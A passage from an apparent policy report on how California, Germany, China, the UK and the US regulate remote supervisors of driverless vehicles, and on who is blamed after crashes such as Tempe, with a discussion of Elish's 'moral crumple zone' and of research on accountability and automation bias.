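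The law also responds to the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when emergency workers reportedly waited up to 53 minutes to reach the companies (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). Cortese's office also mentions about 1,500 stalled Waymo vehicles, but it may have confused vehicles with stops, since Waymo counted 1,593 long stops among at most 829 cars. If a commercial driverless vehicle obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician, a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000.

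Companies will have to report every quarter how quickly their technicians reach a scene and how the companies respond to crashes, blockages and system-wide failures. The DMV will publish summaries for each company. The law does not require companies to report how often remote assistants give wrong answers.

### Germany, China and the United Kingdom

A 2021 German law permits driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must signal when it needs a decision and leave enough time for one. The 2022 implementing ordinance required supervisors to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification. Engineering training may help a supervisor diagnose a fault, but it is less clear that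 a degree helps them judge a traffic scene.

China's transport ministry issued trial guidance in December 2023 that allows robotaxis to operate without anyone on board in designated areas if the city government agrees. There must be at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, a ratio California considered and dropped.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, but leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised in *Remote Driving* (2023) that people abroad should not remotely drive vehicles on British roads until international agreements make the law enforceable against them.

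| Place | Qualifications | Location | Vehicles per worker | Records and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | State permit for remote drivers; licence and company training for assistants | Remote drivers in the US from July 2028; no rule for assistants | No fixed number | Response records every quarter from July 2028 |
| Germany (2021 law and 2022 ordinance) | Technical qualification and driving licence for supervisors | None stated in the 2021 law | No fixed number | Vehicle's keeper stores data on supervisors' interventions and supplies them to the federal authority on request |
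| China (2023 guidance) | Training and the qualifications for that type of transport | None stated | At most three robotaxis | Vehicle records at least the 90 seconds before an accident or system failure |
| UK (2024 Act) | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Regulators can demand safety information from companies |

Germany's records come closest to what an outsider would need to judge remote reviewers, because they cover individual interventions. Someone would still have to examine each case to decide whether the supervisor was right.

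### What US federal law leaves open

In late 2026, US federal law did not set qualifications, a location or a staffing level for the remote assistants who advise robotaxis. Federal regulators mainly oversee vehicles, while the states license drivers. Remote assistants fit neither category well, since they are not part of the vehicle and do not drive it.

Members of both parties have questioned the use of foreign staff. Senator Markey, a Democrat, investigated seven companies, and Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, wrote to the Transportation Department asking it to do the same (Office of Rep. Buddy Carter, 2026). In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The same month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set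 national standards for how these vehicles respond to emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

Cities and states are writing their own rules. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that a revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote workers' hours, set the number of vehicles per worker and require workers to hold a driving licence. One remote centre can serve cars in several cities, so its staff may have to meet different requirements depending on where the car they are helping is.

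### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

In Tempe, Uber met the most basic legal requirement by having a trained employee in the driver's seat. In March 2019, a year after the crash, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

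The difference in treatment doesn't match the NTSB's findings, which listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. But prosecutors have to prove a crime, not just a contributing factor, and it is easier to show that one person looked at a phone than that any one manager's decision was criminal.

Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla with Autopilot on killed a young woman. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

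### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame often falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

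One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts and news reports stressed that the operators had made mistakes, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that in these cases the system made the operators' mistakes likely, and that blaming the operators drew attention away from the system's design.

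These are case studies, so they can't show how often blame falls in the wrong place. The Tempe crash only partly fits the argument. Vasquez had more control than the pilots of a stalling aircraft, because she could have watched the road instead of a television show. But Uber had made it easy for an operator to look away unnoticed, and it faced no criminal penalty for that. The 21 test-track drivers who watched the road and still hit the object would fit Elish's description better than Vasquez does if their crashes had happened on a public road.

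### Does personal responsibility keep people attentive?

The usual argument for making reviewers answer for their mistakes is that they will pay more attention. A car's designer can't watch the road for the driver, so the driver needs a reason to watch it.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more carefully and made fewer errors from relying on it too much. Students held accountable for other things did not show this benefit.

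But the students expected to explain themselves soon after the task, whereas a driver faces prosecution only after a serious crash, which may never happen. If one lapse in 100,000 leads to a crash, a driver can look at a phone every day for years without penalty. Even the camera in Google's test cars did not keep its employees watching the road.

Holding people personally responsible also influences their choices more than it prevents lapses. It can persuade a driver to put a phone away, but it is less likely to help one who is looking at a hazard and expects the car to brake. At a checkpoint, a harsher penalty for misses might simply make screeners flag more items, without making them better at telling threats from harmless objects.

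The rules for screeners suggest a better way to keep people accountable. A screener who misses too many projected images of weapons has to retrain, even if no real weapon gets through. The consequence is mild but frequent enough to influence daily work. Uber could have done something similar by reviewing a sample of each operator's recordings every week.

### The British approach to liability

Under the UK's 2024 Act, by contrast, the person in the driver's seat of a government-authorised self-driving car (the "user-in-charge") can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. If it runs a red light during that time, the company responsible for its authorisation has to answer to the regulator, which can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Companies and senior managers can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them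 false information.

The user keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive. If the car requests a takeover, the user has a set period to respond and becomes responsible for the driving when that period ends. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to notice the software's mistakes unaided, which people do poorly.

A 2018 law lets someone injured by a self-driving car claim from the car's insurer without first proving who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This gives the manufacturer a financial reason to fix the software, since it can't rely on blaming the user.

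The protection would not cover a test driver supervising an unauthorised prototype, as Vasquez was, or a customer using driver assistance. Both would still have to watch the road and could face prosecution if they failed to. A company could therefore avoid the new responsibilities by selling a very capable system as driver assistance. The Act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself, but even an honestly marketed system can make its driver less attentive.

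The Law Commission recommended similar protection for remote drivers. They would be responsible for their own driving, but the company running the service would answer for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection. By the same reasoning, a remote assistant should not be held responsible for errors caused by an ambiguous question or a blocked camera view, though it may be hard to prove afterwards what the assistant could see.
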